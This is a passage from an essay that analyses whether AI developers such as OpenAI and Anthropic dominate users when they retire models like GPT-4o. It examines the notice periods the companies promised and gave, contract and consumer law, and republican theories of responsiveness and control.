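Keeping every model available permanently would also be expensive. Anthropic retired about eight models in 2026. A developer that released eight a year and never retired any would be running forty after five years, many of them with few users.

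When chips are scarce, keeping an old model available can mean slower responses, lower usage limits or higher prices for people using newer models, some of whom may also depend on the service for their work. A few hundred loyal users of an old model do not obviously have a stronger claim to the chips than thousands of people waiting to use another.

These arguments are strongest against a duty to serve a model indefinitely and give much less support to withdrawing it suddenly. Three extra months of access cost far less than permanent access, and users could pay more to cover part of the cost. However, higher prices do not create more chips during a shortage, so users' willingness to pay is not always enough reason to extend access.

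A landlord can be free to take back an apartment but still have to give the tenant time to move out. Similarly, a developer can be free to retire a model but may still have a duty to give users time to switch, especially if it encouraged them to rely on the model.

### When the second premise holds

Ending access interferes with users' choices when it removes an option that matters to them and leaves them worse off than they would have been with fair warning. The case for calling it interference is strongest when the developer encouraged their reliance and they have no good substitute. It is weak for casual users, who can switch easily, and for businesses that chose a model knowing when it would be retired and had enough time to replace it.

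Some users of AI companions fall between these cases. They may be unable to replace what they valued even with a year's notice, but a lasting loss does not by itself show that they were entitled to permanent access. Their complaint is more convincing when the company encouraged the attachment, or suggested that the model would stay and then withdrew it quickly.

The second premise is therefore true of only some retirements, often because of how the developer ends access rather than the fact that it does. A developer that can withdraw a model abruptly has the power to interfere with the users this would leave worse off, even if it always chooses to give them enough time.

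## Promises, notice periods and legal duties

The third premise of the republican argument is that users cannot enforce any limit on a developer's decision to retire a model. Developers do publish minimum notice periods, sign contracts with customers and operate under consumer law. Most of these protections give users time to prepare or some of their money back, but almost none would let them keep a model that its developer wants to retire.

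### Promised and actual notice

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, and three months for image models and specialized variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding. Models labeled "preview" may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner if safety or compliance requires it. These periods apply to its API, not to ChatGPT.

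| Model | Announced | Access ends | Minimum promised | Actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 60 days | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 60 days | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 60 days | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 days | 60 days |
| GPT-5 (API) | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
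| GPT-5.3 Codex (API) | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (API) | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| GPT Image 2 (API) | November 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 | 3 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT) | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | "Plenty of notice" | 15 days |

Anthropic has announced eleven rounds of retirements since September 2024 and met its minimum notice period every time, but the notice it gives has become shorter. In 2025 it gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, while every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. That may be too short for many customers, since most Claude 3 Haiku replacements in Kim's data came late.

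Anthropic also gives each active model a date before which it does not plan to retire it. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, the date is November 9, 2027. This helps customers choose a model more than a notice period does, because they know roughly how long the model should last before they build anything with it. But Anthropic lists these dates under the heading "Tentative retirement date," so they look more like forecasts than guarantees. Some models last no longer than the minimum. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after the date in its full name. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October and is still active, but Anthropic could now retire it at 60 days' notice.

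OpenAI's policy sets no minimum lifespan for its models. A customer who adopts a new OpenAI model on launch day knows only that OpenAI has promised six months' warning before retiring it. Microsoft's customers can have their software look up a model's retirement date from the day the model launches.

Notice is also useful only if it reaches people and is accurate. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. OpenAI's emails have contained mistakes. One in April 2026 announced the end of a model that OpenAI was not retiring, according to a forum thread titled *Deprecation notice*. In another thread, *Clarification needed*, a customer quoted an email that gave December 10 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, a day before the date on OpenAI's website. The customer also could not tell whether the notice covered only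 the dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini or the undated name as well.

### OpenAI's six-month rule

OpenAI probably wrote the current rule in 2026. One of the rule's examples is GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model that OpenAI added to its API on February 24 of that year, according to its changelog. The rule was in place by August 3. The changelog doesn't show when OpenAI adopted the rule, and an earlier version without that example may have existed.

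Within months, OpenAI gave less notice than the rule requires. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions are generally available models, so OpenAI's notice, dated October 14, 2026, committed it to running them until at least April 14, 2027. It plans to shut them down on January 14, 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out the discrepancy and noted that OpenAI's entry doesn't explain it. OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the retirement. The rule allows shorter notice for safety or compliance, but OpenAI has not publicly invoked that exception here. As of late November, it had not moved the date.

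The missing three months leave users less time to switch models. Digital Matters observed that the last weeks before the shutdown fall over Christmas and New Year. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token but reasons by default, which can slow its answers and break older software.

The GPT-4o notice is not typical of OpenAI's record. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and several speech and transcription models. It also gave six months for GPT-5.3 Codex, when the rule required only three, although a developer on its forum had predicted in July that the model would be next to go "with short notice." The other apparent shortfall is the notice for older text-to-speech models, including tts-1, which was about three months. OpenAI might classify these models as specialized, although it had given its transcription models six months.

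OpenAI has also changed the rule. In early August, its three-month category covered only specialized variants of general models, such as those for chat and coding. By November 18 it also included image models. Until then, OpenAI had given about six months' notice for every image model it retired, from DALL·E 2 to GPT Image 1.5. GPT Image 2, released in April 2026, got three months. A customer who chose it in the summer could reasonably have expected six, because the three-month category did not yet include image models. OpenAI also removed its written promise of "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance forces an early retirement.

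Developers can move announced dates earlier or later. In September 2025 OpenAI gave customers six months' notice for some preview models that handle speech, but kept them running until May 2026. It has also made the cutoff for new fine-tuning jobs earlier than first announced. Delays help customers who are running late, but if a developer often grants them, customers may learn to ignore its deadlines.

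### "Plenty of notice"

ChatGPT users had a less precise promise. VentureBeat reported that Altman pledged in August 2025 to give "plenty of notice". When OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's removal, the #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking that promise.

"Plenty" has no fixed length, but OpenAI's other notice periods offer some comparisons. It gave developers three months' notice before removing "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API, and gave business and education customers 64 days before removing GPT-4o from their custom GPTs. Fifteen days is close to the two weeks OpenAI gives as an example of notice for preview models. OpenAI advises businesses not to build critical systems on those models unless they can move quickly.

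OpenAI could reply that chat users need less time than developers because they have no software to rewrite. It could also argue that Altman warned subscribers in August, when he said usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed. But he and a spokesperson reportedly gave reassurances that autumn, which left subscribers little reason to prepare. Someone finishing a novel with GPT-4o, or hoping to end a relationship with a companion gradually, could reasonably think 15 days was not plenty of notice.

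OpenAI could have given GPT-4o's subscribers 90 days' notice, as it later did for o3, but it would have had to keep running the model until the end of April.

### Why a promise can create a duty

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that promises bind people because of the assurance they provide. Suppose one person deliberately leads another to expect them to do something, knowing that the other wants to be sure of it, and both understand what is going on. On Scanlon's account, the first person must then do it unless the other releases them or there is some special justification for not doing it.

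Altman's pledge fits this description well. Subscribers had just lost GPT-4o without warning and wanted assurance that this would not happen again, and Altman answered them publicly as head of the company. On Scanlon's account, OpenAI therefore owed them plenty of notice. It owed this even to subscribers who had changed nothing in response to the pledge, because they too wanted to be able to count on a warning.

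Scanlon also describes a weaker duty that does not require a promise. People who intentionally or carelessly lead someone to expect one thing, and then decide to do another, must take reasonable steps to protect that person from a significant loss. A timely warning is often enough. The reported statement that OpenAI had "no plans" to retire GPT-4o falls under this duty, since it described the company's intentions at the time without promising to keep them. OpenAI could change its plans, but it then had a reason to tell users early.

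Niko Kolodny, the critic of republicanism discussed earlier, and R. Jay Wallace object in "Promises and Practices Revisited" (2003) that Scanlon's account is circular. A promise assures people only if they already believe the promiser has a reason to keep it, but on Scanlon's account the reason comes from the assurance. This problem is less serious for companies, because customers can have other grounds for confidence, such as the business a developer would lose by ignoring its notice periods. If the developer has encouraged that confidence, Scanlon's argument can explain why it also owes customers what it promised.

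Neither duty requires a developer to keep a model running forever, because no developer discussed here has promised that. At most, OpenAI owed GPT-4o's subscribers a longer warning. Special justifications can excuse a broken promise. A serious danger to users would plausibly qualify, but OpenAI did not cite one.

### Rules that developers can rewrite

A company can usually change its own policy without anyone else's agreement, which it could not do with a promise. Thomas Hobbes used a similar point in *Leviathan* (1651) to argue that rulers are not subject to their own laws: "he that can bind, can release." OpenAI's notice rule has this weakness because OpenAI wrote it, decides when the safety exception applies, and can edit the page where it appears.

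Such a rule would be more binding if changes applied only to later models. If OpenAI had kept six months' notice for GPT Image 2 and introduced the three-month period with its next image model, customers could have relied on the rule in place when they chose the model. Because OpenAI applied the new period to an existing model, the rule protects customers only until OpenAI decides to change it.

OpenAI's rule is too weak by Lovett's test for arbitrary power because the company did not follow it for GPT-4o in October. It is also too weak by Pettit's test because customers have no say in its content. Anthropic has a better record of following its own rule, but it can also change that rule. A perfect record is good evidence of what a company will do next, but it does not give customers a way to make the company follow its rule.

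A published rule can still put pressure on a developer, because it gives critics a definite standard to measure the developer against. Digital Matters could show that OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o was three months short, whereas Altman's critics had to argue about the meaning of "plenty." So far the pressure appears to have been slight. On October 30, someone complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the January shutdown came "without required notice," but weeks later the thread had about 200 views and no replies. Large customers may have complained in private.

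The law sometimes limits how an organization can abandon its own policies. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had promised its managers job security and later withdrew the policy. The California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, as long as it gives reasonable notice and leaves intact any benefits that employees have already earned. The case concerned employment, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests that OpenAI could lawfully shorten its notice periods and that customers might object if it did so without warning.

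### Promissory estoppel

American courts can sometimes enforce a promise that is not part of a contract. Under promissory estoppel, a promise can be binding if the person who made it should have expected someone to act on it, that person did, and enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice. In California, whose law governs OpenAI's terms for most users outside Europe, the promise must be clear, the reliance must be reasonable and foreseeable, and the person who relied on the promise must have lost something as a result.

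A claim based on Altman's pledge would be weak. OpenAI would argue that "plenty of notice" is too vague to enforce. A court might find 15 days too short on any sensible reading, but subscribers would still have to show what they lost by relying on the pledge. That would be difficult for someone who kept paying $20 a month because of it, since they received GPT-4o for those months.

API customers have a better case. Six months is a definite period, and OpenAI says it gives notice so that customers have time to test replacements and move. Suppose a company read the six-month rule in August 2026, built a product on GPT-4.1, and then had to hire contractors over Christmas to replace the model. That company could point to a clear promise, a decision based on it and a cost in dollars. OpenAI would probably reply that relying on a web page was unreasonable when the contract lets OpenAI change its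 services.

Even a successful promissory estoppel claim would be unlikely to keep a model available. Courts can limit the remedy to what justice requires, which often means compensation for money someone spent in reliance on the promise. They are also generally reluctant to order a company to continue a complicated service, because the court would have to supervise it. The doctrine is therefore more useful to a business that can document its spending than to a person who wants to keep talking to GPT-4o.

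### What subscribers agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to discontinue its services if it gives advance notice and refunds anything users have paid for and not used. "Services" means products such as ChatGPT, which continues when one model is removed, so OpenAI can treat a model's retirement as an ordinary change to the service rather than a discontinuation. The terms allow changes made "in the usual course of developing our Services" and set no notice period for them.

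OpenAI is contractually committed to giving 30 days' notice of any price increase, however small, and of any change to its terms that seriously harms users. Subscribers got half as much notice before losing GPT-4o.

Subscribers can cancel at any time, but payments are nonrefundable unless the law requires a refund. OpenAI also disclaims any warranty of "quiet enjoyment," a phrase best known from leases, where it means the landlord will not disturb the tenant's use of the property. The terms replace any earlier agreement between the user and the company. They took effect on January 1, 2026, four months after Altman's pledge and four weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal, so OpenAI could argue that they replaced the pledge even if it had once been binding.

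Even if a subscriber still wanted to bring a claim, it would hardly be worth the trouble. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone on the $20 plan, that is at most $240. Users must take most disputes to private arbitration unless they opted out within 30 days of creating an account, though they can use small claims court. They cannot join a class action. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, an arbitrator hears them in batches of up to 50. Thousands of GPT-4o subscribers could in theory have used this process, but each would have had to file a claim.

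Anthropic has reserved similar freedom. The consumer terms it published in 2024 allowed it to modify, suspend or discontinue its services.

### What businesses agree to

Business customers have somewhat stronger rights. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the company must tell customers when an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' written notice to do so. OpenAI has since updated the agreement, but it still included this right in August 2026, according to *OpenAI business terms* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

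Five days is very little time for the kind of testing Verint did before it replaced Claude 3 Haiku. Leaving can also be expensive. If a customer has committed to a minimum spend, the 2025 agreement makes the unpaid remainder due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer terminated "for cause." Leaving over a retired model may not qualify, so a company that left because it had lost the model it needed could still owe OpenAI for the rest of the year.

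In the same agreement, OpenAI also warrants that its services will match its documentation in all material respects, and it defines documentation to include whatever it makes publicly available. The six-month rule is on OpenAI's documentation site. A customer could therefore argue, without relying on promissory estoppel, that shutting down GPT-4o after three months breaches the contract.

OpenAI could reply that documentation describes how a service works rather than how long it lasts, or that the customer's remedy for a reduced service is to leave. It could also change the documentation page. If the customer won anyway, it could normally recover no more than it had paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits. Those limits do not apply to "willful misconduct," but a customer would have trouble showing that an early shutdown was more than an ordinary breach. The customer's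 argument is plausible enough to be useful in a negotiation, although changes to the agreement's wording since 2025 may have weakened it.

Large customers can avoid much of this uncertainty by negotiating. Under the 2025 agreement, a signed order form overrides the standard terms, and OpenAI's later changes to those terms generally do not affect it. A customer with enough bargaining power could use the order form to guarantee access to a particular model until a fixed date.

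OpenAI's contract with the coding tool Cursor illustrates the value and limits of a negotiated agreement, because it restricted when OpenAI could leave but did not oblige it to continue the relationship. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it had decided to cancel the contract after SpaceX bought Cursor. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited period after the change of ownership in which to cancel. OpenAI chose the latest date it could, but said it would not give Cursor any future models in the meantime.

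Smaller customers who pay in advance do not usually get a refund when a model is retired. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, prepaid credits are payment for using its services, so a customer with $500 in credits when GPT-4o shuts down can presumably spend them on GPT-6 Luna.

### European consumer law

Consumers in the European Union have rights that a company's terms cannot remove. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770, the EU's law on digital content and services, covers changes to a service that a consumer uses over a period of time. Removing a model from ChatGPT seems to be such a change, since the subscriber still has the service but can do less with it.

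A company may make such a change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also send details reasonably far in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the information or of the change, whichever is later. The company must refund any payment for the period after the contract ends.

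The directive doesn't specify how many days count as "reasonably in advance," so a French subscriber could dispute whether 15 days was enough for GPT-4o. OpenAI would probably find it easier to show a valid reason. The directive's preamble allows changes made to adapt to a new technical environment or for other important operational reasons, which could include freeing chips for newer models. The company still has to state the reason in its contract. In its *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates*, OpenAI says it has clarified the circumstances in which it changes its services, and it acknowledges that consumers in the European Economic Area have a legal guarantee.

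The preamble also calls for an objective test of whether harm is minor, based on what is normal for services of the same type. A court might therefore accept that losing one of several similar models is a minor change to a general-purpose chatbot, even if a subscriber attached to that model is devastated. The subscriber would have a stronger case if the company had advertised the model as a reason to subscribe.

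Article 19 lets the company, not the consumer, decide whether to keep the old version available. If the company lets consumers keep the unchanged service at no extra cost, they lose the right to end the contract under this article. A developer could do this by leaving GPT-4o in the menu for existing subscribers.

Article 8 of the directive might give users more protection. It requires a service to have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, including continuity, and the company's public statements help determine what is reasonable. Altman's pledge could therefore count in Europe even if OpenAI's contract left it out. If the service falls short, the consumer can ask the company to fix it, which in principle could mean restoring the model for a proper notice period. But the company can refuse if this is impossible or disproportionately expensive, and the consumer would then get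 a price reduction or be able to end the contract. A subscriber paying about $20 a month would probably get back a few weeks' fees.

OpenAI has separate terms, the *Europe Terms of Use*, for people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to ConductAtlas' *14-Day Cooling-Off Period and Refund Right*, these include a right to withdraw within 14 days. That right mostly helps people who have only just subscribed. The directive does not protect businesses, although member states may extend similar rights to small companies. An independent game developer in Germany who used an OpenAI image model through the API for work would generally have to rely on the contract.

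### China's draft rules on humanlike AI

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules specifically for AI companions, services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Most of the draft concerns risks such as dependence and self-harm, but it also covers providers that take a companion feature offline or whose service stops working for technical reasons. They would have to handle the situation properly through measures such as advance notice and a public statement.

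This provision requires providers to manage the end of a companion service with care, but it sets no minimum notice period and gives users no right to a refund or to keep the companion. It also leaves unclear whether replacing the model behind a companion would count as taking a feature offline if the app and the character's name stayed the same. Many of the GPT-4o users that Lai studied would feel the loss of the model even if the app and name remained.

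### The campaign to keep video games playable

The closest parallel to the demand for lasting access comes from video games. In 2024 the publisher Ubisoft shut down the servers for *The Crew*, a racing game that needed a constant internet connection, and people who had bought it could no longer play. Ross Scott, an American YouTuber, started a campaign called Stop Killing Games. Its supporters started a European citizens' initiative called "Stop Destroying Videogames." The European Commission must consider such a petition if it gets a million valid signatures from across the EU, and this one passed that threshold in 2025.

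The initiative asks for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable when they end support. Publishers would have to provide a reasonable way for the games to work without their involvement, for instance by letting players run their own servers. They would not have to keep running servers or give up their intellectual property.

Publishers object that this would make some online games too expensive to create. Their trade association, Video Games Europe, also argues that private servers would lack the protections companies provide for players' data and against illegal content, and that rights holders could be liable for what happened on them. AI developers could raise similar concerns about a retired model running on other people's machines without the developers' safety filters.

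Even a successful initiative creates no rights by itself. The Commission must reply and give its reasons, but it can decline to propose a law. In Britain, the government answered a separate petition from campaigners by saying it had no plans to change consumer law on the issue.

If the EU adopted the proposal for games, it would not automatically help ChatGPT subscribers. Many players paid once for a game that looked like a lasting purchase, while subscribers pay each month for access to a service whose models change. The argument applies better to a business that has paid to fine-tune a specific model. Making a model usable without its developer would also require the developer to hand over the weights.

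### What users can enforce

Outside a negotiated contract, none of these sources gives users a practical way to keep using a hosted model after the date its developer has chosen to retire it.

| Source of the duty | Could a user keep the model? | Could a user get money back? | Could a user leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms for individuals | No | Only if a whole service ends, or the law requires it | Yes, at any time |
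| OpenAI's standard business agreement (2025) | No | Possibly, up to 12 months' payments | Yes, but the rest of a minimum commitment may fall due |
| A negotiated contract | Yes, if it guarantees the model for a period | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Promissory estoppel | Very unlikely | Possibly, for losses caused by relying on the promise | Adds nothing |
| EU Directive 2019/770 | Only in theory, if restoring it is feasible | Yes, usually for the unused period | Yes, free of charge if the harm is more than minor |
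| China's draft rules | No | No | Adds nothing |
| The video games proposal, if adopted | Yes for games, but not for hosted models | Not its purpose | Adds nothing |

The third premise is therefore close to true of a developer's decision whether to retire a model, but less true of how the developer retires it. This difference matters because the strongest complaints about interference are that a developer encouraged reliance and then cut it short. A right to six months' warning would answer most of a software company's complaint, though the company would still lose the model. It would do much less for someone who believes that a companion exists only in GPT-4o.

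The most common protection is the right to leave the service, but this is least useful to people who rely heavily on a particular model. Casual users hardly need it, and for someone who wants GPT-4o, canceling ChatGPT after the model is retired saves $20 a month but doesn't restore access to it.

Legal rights restrain a company only if people are likely to use them. An individual claim worth at most $240, heard in private, gives OpenAI little reason to delay a retirement that would free expensive chips. Business customers have more at stake and can afford lawyers, so they are better able to hold a developer to its published notice periods.

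Developers could give everyone a firmer right with little legal burden by putting those notice periods in the contract and applying any reduction only to models released afterward. OpenAI's terms already give subscribers a similar right to 30 days' notice before a price increase.

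## Responsiveness to users and control by users

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers within days of the first protests, so users seem to have had power over the decision. This is a serious objection to the republican argument's third premise, that users cannot enforce any limit on the developer's decision. But a company can give users what they ask for even when nothing forces it to. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much users influenced OpenAI and whether they could have counted on that influence if OpenAI had been less willing to listen.

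### What the August protest achieved

The protest of August 2025 almost certainly changed what OpenAI did. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that complaints soon filled a question-and-answer session about GPT-5 that Altman held on Reddit. Altman then brought GPT-4o back for subscribers, said OpenAI would double their usage limits for GPT-5, and promised to make the new model's tone warmer. OpenAI had shown no sign of planning these changes before the complaints. Altman admitted that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

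In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a way to measure this kind of influence. In one example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail the student for not reading it, the chance rises to 99%. Dahl's power over the student's reading is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, the request gives Dahl no power.

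The same method works for model retirement. A developer's responsiveness is the probability that it keeps a model if users want it kept, minus the probability that it keeps the model if they don't.

Responsiveness is different from satisfaction. A developer that never retired a model would please its users but have a responsiveness of zero, because it would keep every model whether or not anyone wanted it. Dahl makes a similar point about someone who stands on a street corner and orders drivers to keep to the right, which they were going to do anyway. Dahl also warns about "the problem of the chameleon," a senator who guesses which side will win and votes with it, and who therefore looks very influential if judged by the voting record alone. Similarly, if users get to keep a model that the developer already wanted to keep, that doesn't show that they influenced the decision.

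The August 2025 episode was not a case of this kind, since OpenAI had already removed the model. It also meets two conditions Dahl sets for power: the attempt to influence someone must come before the response, and the two sides must have some connection. Users complained before OpenAI responded, and many complained directly to Altman.

### From responsiveness to control

Users have control to the extent that a developer would keep responding to them even if it became less willing to listen. This distinction between responsiveness and control reflects the republican concern with domination. It is not Dahl's, since he uses "power," "influence" and "control" interchangeably.

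Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, imagines a state run by a conscientious committee that makes every decision for reasons all citizens accept as relevant. Pettit argues that the committee still dominates them, because nothing forces it to decide this way. The citizens would need institutions, such as elections, courts and independent auditors, that made it hard for the committee to decide any other way.

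This example, with invented numbers, shows how much responsiveness to users and control by users can differ. Suppose a developer willing to listen to users keeps a model with probability 0.9 if they want it and 0.1 if they don't, while a developer unwilling to listen keeps it with probability 0.05 either way. The last row of the table adds a contract that lets users insist on keeping the model in most circumstances.

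| Developer | Keeps the model if users want it | Keeps it if they don't | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to listen | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Unwilling | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Unwilling, but bound by a contract | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

If the developer is willing nine times in ten and there is no contract, its average responsiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.72. Users who want the model have an 81.5% chance of keeping it. They have a lot of influence but no control, because responsiveness is zero in the worst case, when the developer is unwilling.

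The contract raises average responsiveness only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.79, because the developer would usually have listened anyway, but it raises the worst case from 0 to 0.7. Someone who judges users' position by the average will consider this a small improvement, while a republican will think it changes their position fundamentally.

The two views differ less when the developer's goodwill is less certain. If the developer is willing only half the time, the contract raises the average from 0.40 to 0.75, a large gain by either standard.

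### The average or the worst case?

Republican theorists look at the worst case because users of a developer that willingly responds to them still depend on its goodwill, as a slave depends on a kindly master's. High average responsiveness does not protect them if the developer loses that goodwill.

Critics look at the average because they weigh each possible interference by its probability. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) argue that anyone who looks at the bare possibility of interference instead must conclude that nobody is ever free. A stranger could stab someone on the street, and a waiter could poison a customer. However improbable, each act depends only on another person's decision. Their main target is a theory that drops the republican requirement that the power be arbitrary, but they think Pettit's theory has a milder form of the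 same problem, because some group could always seize control of the state.

The definition of control used here avoids the most extreme version of this objection because it varies only the developer's willingness to listen and leaves laws, contracts and courts in place. A developer could still break a contract, just as the waiter could still poison the soup, but it would face a penalty, so users have some control.

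Republicans still have to decide how strongly the developer they imagine opposes what users want. A company prepared to go bankrupt to get rid of a model would ignore any contract, so if that is the worst case, no user could ever have control. It is more reasonable to imagine a developer that doesn't care what users want but still cares about its money and legal position. That choice depends partly on a judgment about which kinds of developer are realistic, so probability still matters in the republican view, though less.

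Carter and Shnayderman also point out that the probability-based view can explain much of what is wrong with having to please the powerful. Someone who avoids interference only by flattering a master cannot both stop flattering and keep the same options, and so is less free. Campaigning to keep a model can be a burden of this kind. The accounts in Wu's study posted under #keep4o nearly ten times each on average. If users can keep a model only by protesting repeatedly, they lack the option of keeping it and spending that time on other things, which critics can also count as a loss of freedom.

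### Two decisions, two outcomes

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests of August 2025 but retired it on schedule in February 2026, although users posted more under #keep4o the second time. Much else had changed between the two decisions.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | 15 days |
| People losing access | Users of ChatGPT's consumer plans, free and paid | Subscribers, since free users had already lost it |
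| Replacement | GPT-5, in its first days and with a faulty router | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Protest | Widespread complaints on Reddit and X | The heaviest #keep4o posting, and a threat to cancel subscriptions |
| Result | Restored for subscribers | Removed on the announced date |

One interpretation is that OpenAI did what it wanted both times. In August it was willing to bring GPT-4o back, on terms it set itself. In February it wasn't, though devoted users wanted the model at least as much as they had in August. If OpenAI's attitude was what changed, then in August the company was responding to users who had no control over its decision.

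Some of OpenAI's public conduct suggests that it had little affection for GPT-4o. Wu notes that OpenAI had the model write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration for GPT-5. OpenAI also presented lower levels of "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But OpenAI still listened to users and restored the model in August, after the eulogy, which makes it harder to explain the February decision by a dismissive attitude alone.

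The other interpretation is that OpenAI followed its users' preferences both times, and that those preferences had changed. The August launch disrupted a huge number of people's routines at once, including many with no special loyalty to GPT-4o. Some wanted other models back, higher limits, or simply the ability to choose a model. OpenAI reported that by January the "vast majority" of use had moved to GPT-5.2 and only a tiny share of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. A developer could therefore have restored the model in August and retired it in February while remaining equally responsive to its users as a whole.

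The heavier posting in February does little to undermine this interpretation, because it shows that the campaign had grown more active, but not that more people wanted GPT-4o. Wu counted original posts on X with one hashtag, which was new in August and had an organized movement behind it by February. Much of the August protest took place elsewhere and without the hashtag. One Reddit post accusing OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. A smaller group can also produce more posts if its members post more often.

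The second interpretation is weakened by the fact that people who have moved to a new model have not asked the company to remove the old one. Most GPT-5.2 users probably had no opinion about GPT-4o. Removing it serves their preferences only if they benefit, such as through faster answers from the freed chips or better models from staff who no longer have to maintain the old one. OpenAI claimed a benefit of this kind but did not say how large it was.

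Users could not stop the retirement of GPT-4o in February, but their protests may have achieved more than that result suggests. Subscribers had the model for six months longer than OpenAI first intended, and the company said that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Neither interpretation refutes the third premise. Even if OpenAI was following the majority in February, it chose to do so, decided how to measure the majority's preferences, and judged when the minority had become too small. OpenAI resembles Pettit's conscientious committee, which may decide well but does not have to.

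### Whose preferences should count

Responsiveness is defined by what "users" want, but people disagree about who counts as a user. OpenAI could count everyone who uses ChatGPT, only those who pay, or only those who would notice GPT-4o's removal. GPT-4o's supporters were a very small share of all ChatGPT users but made up most of those who would notice.

Counting everyone equally favors the majority even when each of its members has little at stake. Suppose that retiring a model would give 100 million people answers a fraction of a second faster but deprive 100,000 people of something they regard as a companion. A majority would probably vote to retire the model. If the company instead weighed how much each person stood to lose, it might keep the model, but it would have to compare very different kinds of loss, and people would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

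In Pettit's theory of legitimacy, each citizen is one of many, so nobody can expect to constrain the state without regard for the effect on everyone else. A minority that demanded more control than others have would be seeking the kind of power over them that republicans object to. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's supporters could not demand a veto over how OpenAI uses chips that other customers also need.

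Users could demand an equal part in the process for retiring models. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether citizens have enough control. A homeowner whose property loses value because of a zoning decision should be able to regard the loss as bad luck rather than as someone else's will imposed on them. This is possible only if everyone has equal access to the system that constrains the decision, and if that system makes officials decide for reasons that everyone can accept as relevant. Majority rule isn't enough, since Pettit rejects Rousseau's idea that those who lose a vote should see the majority's will as their own.

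OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o fails this test. Even the model's supporters could accept a shortage of chips or staff as a relevant reason, but they had no formal way to question OpenAI's figures or propose an alternative. Their complaints are consistent with this conclusion. In Wu's study, 15% of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it. This was the most common main topic, just ahead of people's experiences with the model. However, resentment alone does not prove domination, because people can also resent a decision that was made fairly. Pettit treats domination as an objective condition, which people can be in without noticing.

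Pettit developed the test for states, which claim a monopoly of power over people who mostly cannot leave. A chatbot company has far less power over its customers, so it probably does not owe them anything close to an equal share in running the business. Users could more modestly ask the company to state in advance how low a model's usage would have to fall for it to retire the model, and to let someone independent check the numbers. With a published threshold, subscribers could at least have tried to keep GPT-4o's usage above it.

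### What cancelled subscriptions add

Users can tell a developer what they want by protesting, but this works only if the developer cares. Canceling a subscription costs the developer money, so it can influence even one that is indifferent to its users. In the invented example, cancellations would raise the unwilling developer's responsiveness above zero. Commercial pressure is therefore the best reason to think that users had some control, and not just a sympathetic developer.

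Users put some pressure of this kind on OpenAI in August 2025. Ticong reported that several people in the Reddit thread said they had canceled in protest, and the user who wrote the "bait-and-switch" post declared, "I'm done." Neither account gives the total number of cancellations, so it is hard to tell whether they influenced OpenAI. Altman's public explanation was about what people liked in GPT-4o, not revenue. Restoring the model only for subscribers fits a commercial motive, but it also fits a shortage of computing power, which Altman warned about in the same few days.

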